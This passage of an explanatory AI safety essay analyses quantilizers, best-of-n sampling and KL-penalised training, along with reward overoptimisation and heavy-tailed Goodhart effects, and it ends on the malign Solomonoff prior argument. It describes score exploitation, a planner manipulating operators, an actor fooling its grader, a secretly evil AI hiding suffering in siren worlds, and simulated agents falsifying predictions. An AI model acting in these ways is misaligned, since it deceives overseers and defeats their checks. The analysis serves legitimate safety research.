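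The bound also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose one action in 100 does 100 units of harm that the score ignores, and another one in 100 does 100 units of good that it also ignores. Under the base distribution, the harm and good cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might keep only the harmful actions and do 100 units of harm every time. The bound still holds for the harm alone, which averaged one unit before selection, but the good no longer offsets it. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

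Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when this problem removes the quantilizer's advantage. He splits true performance into the score and an "implicit reward" that the score omits, and assumes that human demonstrations do acceptably well on the implicit reward. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either maximising the score or imitating the demonstrations offers a better one. If it has no limit in either direction, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

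The bound also covers only one decision at a time. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten separate decisions, a particular combination of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. In one thought experiment, a program buys or sells a share every minute, and each choice has a base probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the record as software. No single trade can become more than twice as likely, but some sequence of trades would encode a dangerous AI. Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the guarantee, but choosing from the top 1% of million-trade sequences would hardly affect any individual trade.

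Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the true aim. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line, but its score depended on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to move forward but scored points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, so they only approximated the procedure that the proof covers.

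Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee held in theory only for pinball, so the quantilizer's success on the robot task must have had another cause. Carey's explanation is that the demonstrations with more lean were also better ones. These results support mild selection over maximising, but they are weak evidence that mild selection improves on copying people.

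### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n has nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer. It can output x only if at least one of its n draws is x, and the chance of that is at most n·P(x), where P is the base distribution. The expected value of any non-negative loss is therefore at most n times its expected value under P. Best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

This proof doesn't use the score, so the limit holds for any rule that picks one of n draws, even if an adversary picks. If one response in a million is catastrophic and the adversary chooses among 1,000, those 1,000 will include a catastrophic response at most one time in 1,000. The adversary can do more over many rounds, because each choice among 1,000 responses can carry about ten bits of information, and these bits add up as the trades did.

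Within the same limit, best-of-n selects a little less strongly than a quantilizer. About 37% of the time, all 100 draws in best-of-100 miss the top 1% of the base distribution, so the output comes from outside it. The average output of best-of-100 is at the 99.0th percentile by score, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. But best-of-n doesn't need an estimate of where the top 1% begins.

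To find its KL divergence, replace each draw's score by its rank u, a number between 0 and 1 that is uniform under the base distribution. The highest of n such ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u], and the average of ln u for the winning draw is −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the divergence is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 16 the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats.

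| n | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Average percentile | Highest possible catastrophe rate, from a base rate of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.6 | 94.1 | 0.0016% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.2 | 99.0 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 99.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.4 | 99.998 | 6% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can do no more than choose the better response every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

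The formula never understates the divergence, but it can overstate it because it treats ranks as continuous. When the base distribution has only a few possible outcomes, the draws repeat, and further draws add little. For the loaded die, the formula gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16, when the true divergence is 1.75. For best-of-1,000, which nearly always yields a six, it gives 5.91 when the true divergence is 3.91. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. If no response is likelier than one in a billion, the error for n = 1,000 is below 0.002 nats. The formula therefore works well for long answers but poorly for yes-or-no questions.

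### Training with a KL penalty

Best-of-n has to generate n responses for each one it delivers. The alternative is to train the model so that its first response is already likely to score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward r(x), with a KL penalty for moving away from its original distribution P. This is the same trade-off between score and divergence as before, so it has the same kind of optimum:

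Q*(x) = P(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Here β is the price of divergence, the reciprocal of the earlier β, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started. In the Bayesian reading, P is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence. When β is 2, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 1.6, and when β is 0.5 it multiplies it by 7.4. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty in these terms as a modest update.

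Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty the model would collapse onto its highest-reward responses even if the reward were perfect, because the plain objective penalises any probability placed on responses other than the best. They list studies in which training for reward made language models less fluent or less varied, in tasks from translation to code generation. They also distinguish between defining the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. The Bayesian reading does not prevent the first failure, because a sound update on bad evidence still produces the wrong distribution.

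Filtering and fine-tuning can produce the same distribution, Q*. A machine can sample from Q* exactly by drawing responses and discarding them until it accepts one, and a perfectly trained model can do so in a single pass. The model is an amortised policy, which generates its response without comparing it with any others because the selection took place during training. Their outputs would be indistinguishable. A definition of goal-directedness that requires a search would count the machine but not the model, although both favour high-reward responses to exactly the same degree.

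The formula describes the optimum, which actual training may not reach. Whether reinforcement learning also adds abilities to a model is a question about language-model agents.

### Where true reward turns down

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as selection against an imperfect reward model continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher. They kept a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

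At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, where n is about 147, and returns to its starting level when n is about 24 million.

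The square root is easy to explain when rewards are normally distributed. If the base model's rewards have a standard deviation of σ, multiplying its probabilities by exp(r/β), where β is again the penalty, raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ·√(2·KL). Korbak and colleagues had listed a roughly linear relationship between reward and √KL among the regularities that their theory did not yet explain.

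Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about ten nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

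Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve to different forms of Goodhart's law. If the proxy equals gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise. When the gold reward and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward. This flattens the curve but cannot make it decline. They think the decline is mostly due to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

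The KL penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but gold reward was no better than if the researchers had stopped unpenalised training at the same divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the strength of different methods, because a change unrelated to reward can add a lot of divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding little.

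These experiments date from 2022 and had no neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The part that depends on K is the square-root law again. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data give no grounds for preferring any response outside that set. The best available choice is therefore the top response among those compared, and the expected maximum of 2M normal draws exceeds their average by at most σ·√(2·ln 2M). The full result also includes the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data can't reliably guide further selection.

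To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which gold reward peaked. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the √ln M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a plain ln M curve explained 99.0%, and a curve proportional to √M explained 80.3%. That experiment can't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms, but √ln M fit better for the larger proxies.

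In practice, extra data permits only slightly more selection. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%. The theory explains the ceiling better than the decline. It assumes normally distributed rewards and a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data, and under those assumptions excess selection is wasted but does no harm. Real reward models make worse errors than this idealised proxy.

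### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty protects against very large errors in the proxy score. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, with no gain in true utility.

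Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t², so errors above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹². If we raise this to 10⁻⁵ and leave everything else in proportion, the average score goes up by at least 10, because one response in 100,000 now scores over a million. The divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, because the model behaves exactly as before the rest of the time. With larger values of t, the same gain requires even less divergence.

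A quantilizer couldn't do this unless q were 10⁻⁷ or less, because the change makes some responses ten million times as likely. KL divergence averages the logarithm of such ratios over the new distribution, so an enormous ratio adds little to the divergence if the response remains rare. A small divergence is therefore not evidence that rare harms have stayed rare. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a model only 0.1 nats from that base could produce it 1.2% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps its probability at or below 0.01%, even though the quantilizer can be 4.6 nats from the same base.

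Results are better when errors are light-tailed. If they are also independent of true utility, and utility itself has a light tail and no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal model's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The tails also matter when one conditions on a high score instead of applying a penalty. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, raising the threshold eventually selects for errors alone, and average utility returns to its base level. Quantilizers share this weakness as q shrinks, losing their benefit even though their bound on harm still holds.

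To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Both results suggest light tails, but only for these models, and light-tailed scores do not strictly prove that the errors in them are light-tailed too.

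The theorem also shows only that bad low-divergence models exist, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that training with an ordinary penalty would usually find them. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, where larger errors may raise reward more easily than better responses do. In practice, errors are probably not independent of utility, so the reassuring theorem doesn't fully apply either. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

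One remedy they mention is to bound the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and about 148, so the optimal model can't make any response more than about 148 times as likely as before. This restores a guarantee like the quantilizer's.

Soft best-of-n sampling draws n responses and picks one at random, with weights of exp(r/β), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Aouad and colleagues cite 2025 work by Verdun and colleagues that uses it to approximate training with a KL penalty. Their own experiments applied the same weights to pools of 8,192 responses, and the peaks followed the same √ln M curve as with ordinary best-of-n. They also cite evidence that adjusting the score pessimistically or combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation. When applied to best-of-n, all these methods still choose from n draws, so none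 can make a response more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, however heavy the tail of the error. Raising a response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ would take at least ten million draws.

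## A planner with no wants of its own

Some programs search for a plan instead of a response. The user describes a result, and the program looks for steps that would bring it about, prints the best sequence it finds and stops. It doesn't carry out any of the steps, and it loses nothing if the user discards the plan. The plan may be dangerous to follow, even though the program's lack of aims makes it seem safe. So it isn't obvious whether safety depends on the program or on the plan.

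In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed this case in a long online conversation whose transcript is public. Ngo thought that an AI could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. He suggested picturing a paperclip maximiser as a faulty time machine, similar to the Outcome Pump, whose outputs lead to more paperclips. If one of those outputs leads to tiny machines that kill the programmers and make more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search for paperclips will find that output whether or not a mind conducts the search.

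Ngo raised the case of a system that only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans. He also saw no obvious difference in safety between a program that sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and one whose users retype the sequence into an email.

Ngo then described a planner that receives a situation and a goal, and prints a plan for that situation, even if nobody is in it. The planner reasons about consequences, but it doesn't choose its words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner is possible in principle and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and pointed out that anybody could give it the real world as the hypothetical situation. Nate Soares, who moderated, noted that the planner still only describes a plan, while the agent people fear carries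 it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code outside the planner could remove that difference.

That is true, but someone has to add the line of code. When a program prints its plan for a person instead, that person takes the place of the line and can refuse to carry out the plan. How much protection this gives depends on whether they can recognise a bad plan.

Ngo also hoped that limiting the output might help, for example by letting the planner print only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints an instruction for Ngo to go and save the world, which is perfectly safe but useless. If a short plan is useful because people couldn't have thought of it, the planner still had to do the difficult search behind it, so short plans aren't automatically safe. But people would have to fill in the missing steps, and they would mostly do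 so in ordinary ways.

Ngo's other proposal was to train a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI that designed nanomachines and spent 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators would be lethal. He added that the distinction between solving the problem and manipulating people needn't be as sharp inside the machine as it is for us. If a plan's score depends on whether people follow it, persuading them is one of its steps.

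### The paperclip script

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) makes a similar argument about a language model that isn't built to search. In its story, the model has no wants, no memory between queries, and only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model prints a short script. The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

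The user doesn't run the script, but the essay considers what could happen if they did. It might crash, or it might place a dozen orders. In the worst case, some of the generated programs improve the coordination between the others, and the collection becomes a self-improving system that pursues paperclips. No part of the original model wanted this. The model produced the script because it was a good answer to the question, and training had made good answers easy to find.

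In Yudkowsky's version, the danger comes from searching. The only searches in the essay are the training that produced the model and what happens when somebody runs the script. The danger is that a system very good at general tasks brings harmful solutions within reach.

A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objects that it presents an intuition as an argument, and says it is clearly false that agency and optimisation power are independent. *Agents are dangerous* similarly holds that optimisation can be dangerous but that agents are more likely to be, partly because they can give themselves more optimisation power. The story in *Optimality is the tiger* supports this, since the worst harm requires a loop that keeps querying the model and acting on its answers. The essay also concedes that the user could easily decline to run the script, which would be less likely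 if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run.

### Which plans are common among those that work

Put as an argument about any planner, the case for blaming the plan has four premises.

1. The result is so hard to achieve that very few plans would work.
2. What a plan does when somebody follows it depends on the plan and the world, whoever found it.
3. Most of the working plans that the search is likely to find are harmful.
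4. Somebody follows the plan.

The second premise is close to a truism, and a careful reader can dispute the fourth. The argument depends mostly on the third, which does not follow from the first but is easy to overlook because it seems to. Suppose a program searches for the 100-digit combination of a safe. Only one combination works, so the search applies about 332 bits of selection, far more than any working Outcome Pump could, yet the combination it prints does nothing except open the safe.

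Yudkowsky allowed for cases like this. He said that if printing a machine-checkable proof of a hard theorem could somehow save the world, he would immediately turn to that, because a program that only proved theorems would be much easier to make safe. He worried about tasks such as designing nanomachines, which have to work in a complicated world with people in it.

Conditioning makes the third premise precise. Take a base distribution over the plans that a search might propose, and keep those that would work. Then

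odds of harm among working plans = odds of harm among all plans × P(works | harmful) / P(works | harmless).

For example, suppose that one plan in a million is harmful in the base distribution. If harmful plans are 100 times as likely to work as harmless ones, only about one working plan in 10,000 is harmful. They have to be a million times as likely to work before the odds are even. That can happen if the request is for as many paperclips as physics allows, since probably no harmless plan would work at all. But a factory can fill a request for a million paperclips by Friday, so harmless plans can work there. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defender of the third premise has to show that hard tasks favour harmful plans by a factor large enough to outweigh their rarity.

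*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* comes close to asserting this. It describes drawing a random plan from all plans anyone could write, weighted by length, and knowing only that the plan would achieve something like a fast computer emulation of a human brain. It argues that following the plan would very probably kill everyone, because succeeding at such a task usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.

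This may well be true of that distribution. But if the weighting favours short plans, the plans it favours have no room to describe the necessary engineering. Many of the short plans that worked would probably amount to "build a powerful searcher and let it run", which resembles the problem of hypotheses that contain agents. A planner that learned from the work of engineers would propose very different plans. One commenter on the essay objects similarly to imagining neural networks drawn at random from all those that fit their training data. Training favours simple networks, so the commenter thinks one should imagine drawing from those.

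Yudkowsky also expected danger because of the searcher's abilities. He thought that skill at designing nanomachines would come close to skill at outwitting people, just as a system that learns to drive red cars will be very nearly able to drive blue ones. He called this the default result of training, not a necessity. Ngo asked how much extra reward a designer of nanomachines would get from modelling people, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky replied that evolution rewarded humans for chipping handaxes and scheming against rivals, not for producing nuclear power, and that the same abilities later let them build reactors.

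*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* begins with counterevidence that AIs far less general than people had expected solved several of the field's grand challenges, including chess. Yudkowsky himself said he couldn't have predicted that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, would be possible at such a low level of general intelligence, though he doubted that the same kind of program could develop nanotechnology. These examples show that a task's difficulty alone doesn't imply a need for broad, dangerous abilities, but they don't show which tasks do need them.

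### Fooling the rater

A planner can also go wrong by printing a plan that only appears to achieve the stated result. Many proposed designs have an actor that suggests plans and a grader that rates them. The actor is designed only to find the plan with the highest rating. If the user wants diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce.

This encourages score exploitation, because a plan can get a high rating either by producing diamonds or by causing a grading error. The actor needn't tamper with any equipment, since the grader may be only a formula inside the program.

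As with best-of-n sampling, the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that one plan in a million contains something, perhaps a confusing argument, that makes the grader give it an impossibly high rating. A planner that compares a million random plans has a 63% chance of printing one of these. If a plan has 20 steps, with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and about 10¹⁴ of them get such a rating. An exhaustive search is certain to return one of them.

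Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but the grader may lose this advantage over the actor when the actor uses information about how the grader works to search for its weaknesses. Similarly, checking an honest proof is much easier than finding the flaw in a false proof that someone designed to fool the checker.

Two critics of these designs illustrate the problem with a parable about a schoolboy. In one version, his mother gets him to care about her ratings of how hard he works and how well he behaves. In the other, she gets him to care about working hard and behaving well. At first the two boys act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that takes her son near the gym, so the first boy starts to spend his time there. When he becomes extremely clever, he finds a pattern of scribbles that makes his model of his mother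 return a rating of ten million. The second boy might be able to find the scribbles too, but he has no reason to look for them.

The critics conclude that the failure comes from the design, not from an intrinsic difficulty of alignment. Their evidence is that simpler goals don't seem to help. A superintelligent actor would exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a strawberry as surely as one for human values. If complicated values caused the problem, we would expect simple goals to be easier.

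The critics are right that nobody has to build a planner this way. But the second boy also compares plans, and he makes errors when he does. He is safer because he considers relatively few plans and because they come from someone who wants to work hard. Like a quantilizer, he selects weakly from a good base distribution. Building a machine like him avoids one severe problem, but it requires giving the machine the right values in the first place, and the critics accept that other things could go wrong there.

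### Generating and rating

People in this debate often cite programs that generate pictures of faces as a reason for optimism. These programs learned from examples, without anyone defining a face for them, and their pictures don't seem to leave out anything important, such as noses. Perhaps a machine could learn what people value in the same way.

However, generating faces is easier than rating them accurately enough to guide a strong search. A generator only has to produce typical faces, and hardly anybody will notice if one picture in a million comes out badly. A rater has to be right about every picture the search can reach, including pictures unlike any in its training data. If it badly overrates one picture in a billion, a search of all possible pictures will find the mistake every time. This is why pictures that maximise the output of an image classifier tend to look bizarre, even when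 the classifier recognises ordinary photographs very well.

The two can also work together. Some image generators use a classifier to steer an otherwise typical sample towards a description. This favours pictures that are realistic and match the description, much as training with a KL penalty favours likely responses with high rewards. A planner could similarly sample plausible plans and keep the ones that rate well. Using a generator this way may make a learned rater good enough to use, because the search seldom reaches plans that the rater misjudges.

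The objection is that this method gives up some quality for typicality. Faces are common in pictures, so the classifier only has to steer the generator slightly to produce them. If the training data had contained no faces, the classifier would have to steer much more strongly, and the results would probably be worse. A plan to cure a disease that nobody has cured may present the same problem. The method is most dependable for results that people already know roughly how to achieve.

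### Siren worlds

The "siren worlds" thought experiment (2014) applies the same reasoning to whole futures. It begins with a secretly evil AI whose designers allow it only to describe future worlds for people to inspect, with instructions for creating them. The AI carries out this task honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It therefore designs a world that passes every inspection and hides as much suffering as possible in the parts too complicated for people to examine.

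The thought experiment then removes the AI. If such a world is possible, an exhaustive search for the most attractive possible world may find it even though no one designed it. In a "marketing world", everything serves to make a good impression on the inspector, but the world need not conceal anything evil. Its inhabitants might be puppets that smile constantly, whereas people in a truly happy world would sometimes do other things.

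Looking good doesn't make a world bad. If appearance and quality were unrelated among the worlds that pass inspection, the most attractive one would on average be as good as any other. The argument therefore needs a trade-off in which the last improvements in appearance make the world worse. The puppets are an example, since a controller who can make them do anything can get them to outscore free people on almost any scale the inspector uses. Such trade-offs are plausibly common when appearance is pushed to the extreme, but the thought experiment doesn't prove it.

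A search returns a deceptive world less often when more decent worlds also pass inspection. In the following invented calculation, deceptive worlds make up 10⁻⁹ of the space and always pass inspection. The planner draws worlds at random and prints the first that passes.

| Share of the space that is decent and passes | Average draws until one passes | Chance that it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | one in a million |
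| 10⁻⁶ | about a million | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 500 million | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² | about a billion | 99.9% |

A stricter inspection moves the planner down the table because it rejects more of the decent worlds while the deceptive ones still pass. Asking for a result that few decent worlds contain has the same effect. In the last row, a planner would need about 10¹² draws to find one decent world, and about a thousand deceptive worlds would pass inspection before then.

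The rule for choosing a world also matters. Suppose deceptive worlds always get the highest ratings and the planner prints the top-rated world out of ten billion draws. It will then print a deceptive one more than 99.99% of the time in every row. With only 10,000 draws, the planner in the first row would have about ten decent worlds to choose from and a 0.001% chance of drawing a deceptive one.

Another way to limit the search is to consider only worlds that people could reach through real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices lead to about 33.5 million futures. If these were random draws from the same space, the chance that at least one was deceptive would be about 3%. These futures should also include more decent worlds than random draws would, because people picked the choices for their importance. This protection fails if one of the choices is to switch on an AI that is trying to pass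 the inspection.

An evil planner can print a deceptive world every time, in any row of the table. Replacing it with a planner that has no wants and stops at the first acceptable world reduces the chance of a deceptive world to one in a million in the first row, but only to 99.9% in the last. The planner's lack of wants therefore protects well when decent plans are common and the search is mild. It gives almost no protection when decent plans are much rarer than harmful ones that pass the same test, or when the search is wide enough to find the rater's worst mistakes.

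## Prediction from a prior that contains agents

A pure predictor does less than the planner with no wants. It takes in data and samples a continuation, without searching for one that would work or maximising a score. It can still go wrong even when it is accurate, because the process that produced the data may include agents. An accurate prediction of what an agent would write can serve that agent's aims as well as the agent's own writing would.

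The debate about this began with an idealised predictor, for which one can at least try to count the bits.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computer program could generate. It weights hypotheses by simplicity and updates the weights by Bayesian reasoning, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains.

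The hypotheses are all the binary programs that a chosen computer can run. A program of L bits has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance that L flips of a fair coin would produce it. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it.

This amounts to rejection sampling over programs. One flips coins to write a program, runs it, and discards it unless its output begins with the data seen so far. The prediction is the next bit of output from the first program that passes. Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs pass: a 10-bit one that alternates forever, and a 15-bit one that prints 01011. The shorter program is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be drawn as the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%.

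The method's total prediction error is bounded. If a program of length L generates the data, the prior gives those data a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, however long they run on. The sum of log₂(1/probability) over every bit that occurs therefore never exceeds L. Giving a 1% chance to something that then happens adds 6.6 bits to this sum, so if L is 1,000, the predictor can make at most 150 errors of that size. The bound doesn't limit when these errors happen, so one could still come when it does the most harm.

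Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses two well-known problems. The weights depend on the choice of computer, and no program can calculate them. The usual answers are that predictions made with different choices converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these answers are in tension.

### How agents get into the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its hypotheses could manipulate the people who rely on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length, in roughly seven steps, and only the first follows from the definition of the prior.

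1. Running time costs nothing. A program that runs a whole universe from its beginning can therefore be shorter than one that describes only the Earth, because the universe may have started in a simpler state.
2. Some very short programs produce universes with intelligent inhabitants.
3. Some of these inhabitants discover that their physics is a short program, and realise that their actions affect predictions in other universes.
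4. They care about those universes, and can simulate them well enough to find people who use the prior for important decisions.
5. They can control the part of their own universe that the program reads out as its output.
6. They reproduce the data correctly until an important decision comes up, then output a false prediction that suits them.
7. The programs that contain them have a total weight at least comparable to that of the honest programs that fit the same data.

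For the second step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. The rule takes as little as 6 bytes in some programming languages. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading out a cell, for a total of 16. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has produced such a pattern, and Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Even 1,000 bytes is small compared with the data preceding an important decision, which Xu puts at a million bytes or more.

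The seventh step is the hardest to assess. An honest program has to describe our universe and then single out one sensor in it, which takes many bits because a universe contains so many places from which one could read data. The simulators save some of these bits by copying only places where somebody is about to make an important decision with the prior. Xu guesses that they can ignore all but one universe in a million to a billion, because the others use versions of the prior that give the simulators little weight. He also guesses that they can ignore all but one decision in a thousand. Together, these guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

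Which program gets more weight depends heavily on the details, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose both programs use the same laws of physics and equally simple starting conditions. The honest program needs another 300 bits to find the sensor. The second program needs 50 bits to specify where to read the output and 200 to specify which decision the simulators copied, so it is 50 bits shorter and has about 10¹⁵ times the weight. If only one civilisation in a thousand bothers with the scheme, the second program's advantage shrinks by just 10 bits. But if specifying the decision takes 300 bits instead of 200, the honest program has the advantage by the same factor of 10¹⁵. Nobody knows how to measure any of these quantities to within 100 bits.

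### Objections to the malign prior

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then goes wrong need not be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. Nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the inhabitants decide on it themselves and their decision follows from the laws of their universe. This answer is sound, but the argument then depends on the third and fourth steps to establish that such a decision is reasonably likely.

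Another objection is that civilisations with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest civilisation may dominate. A hundred equally simple ones could also hold a kind of lottery, in which each acts with 1% probability.

A more technical objection to the fifth step is that the inhabitants of a simulated universe never see the program's output, so they can't tell which events it reads out or whether a given event appears as a one or a zero. A critic concluded that they could only guess, and that reasonable agents would not devote many resources to a guess. Defenders reply that the inhabitants can write the same message in many conspicuous places. The message only has to be easier to read out than the data from an ordinary camera, whose builders didn't design it with this in mind. This reply makes control seem possible,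 but it doesn't show that anyone would think it worth the effort.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the seventh step. They point out that finding the right sensor is as hard for the simulators as for the honest program. If the simulators gain by sampling only from important and exploitable worlds, a program could sample from those worlds without any simulators. Cohen and Hutter think this program would be simpler. They add that if it weren't simpler, we should also believe that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our observations.

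Defenders answer that "important and exploitable" is short in English but may be very long in code. A few simple laws could produce the same distribution with a shorter description, because the inhabitants would work out which worlds are important. Which description is shorter depends on the language, as with the complexity of wishes. Cohen and Hutter's objection does show that the simulators' advantage cannot be taken for granted.

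In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly accepts an argument he had doubted. He had assumed that if Solomonoff induction gave serious weight to simulators, we should too. He now thinks it would give them more weight than we should, because its prior doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under that prior, the data could as easily have come from inside a star. Specifying that they come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker takes extra bits, and simulators who care about decision-makers help to explain why the data come from there.

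Wyeth still lists many conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power to spare, and the simulators may also have to coordinate with rivals. The simulators' hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. A correspondent replied that the simulators could keep restarting from the latest point in our history. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", which seems fair given how many steps in the argument are uncertain.

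Since nobody can run Solomonoff induction, the argument matters in practice only if it extends to predictors that people can build. Xu suggests that penalising running time might help, because the simulators need so long to evolve and study other universes. But a reviewer of Xu's essay thinks the problem would threaten any sufficiently powerful system that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations might be simulating it. A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes limiting both the length and the running time of programs, which preserves the same sort of error bound. Another commenter objects that a program with aims could still wait arbitrarily long before making its one false prediction. The bound allows this but doesn't make such a program likely.

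### Asking a predictor for rare text

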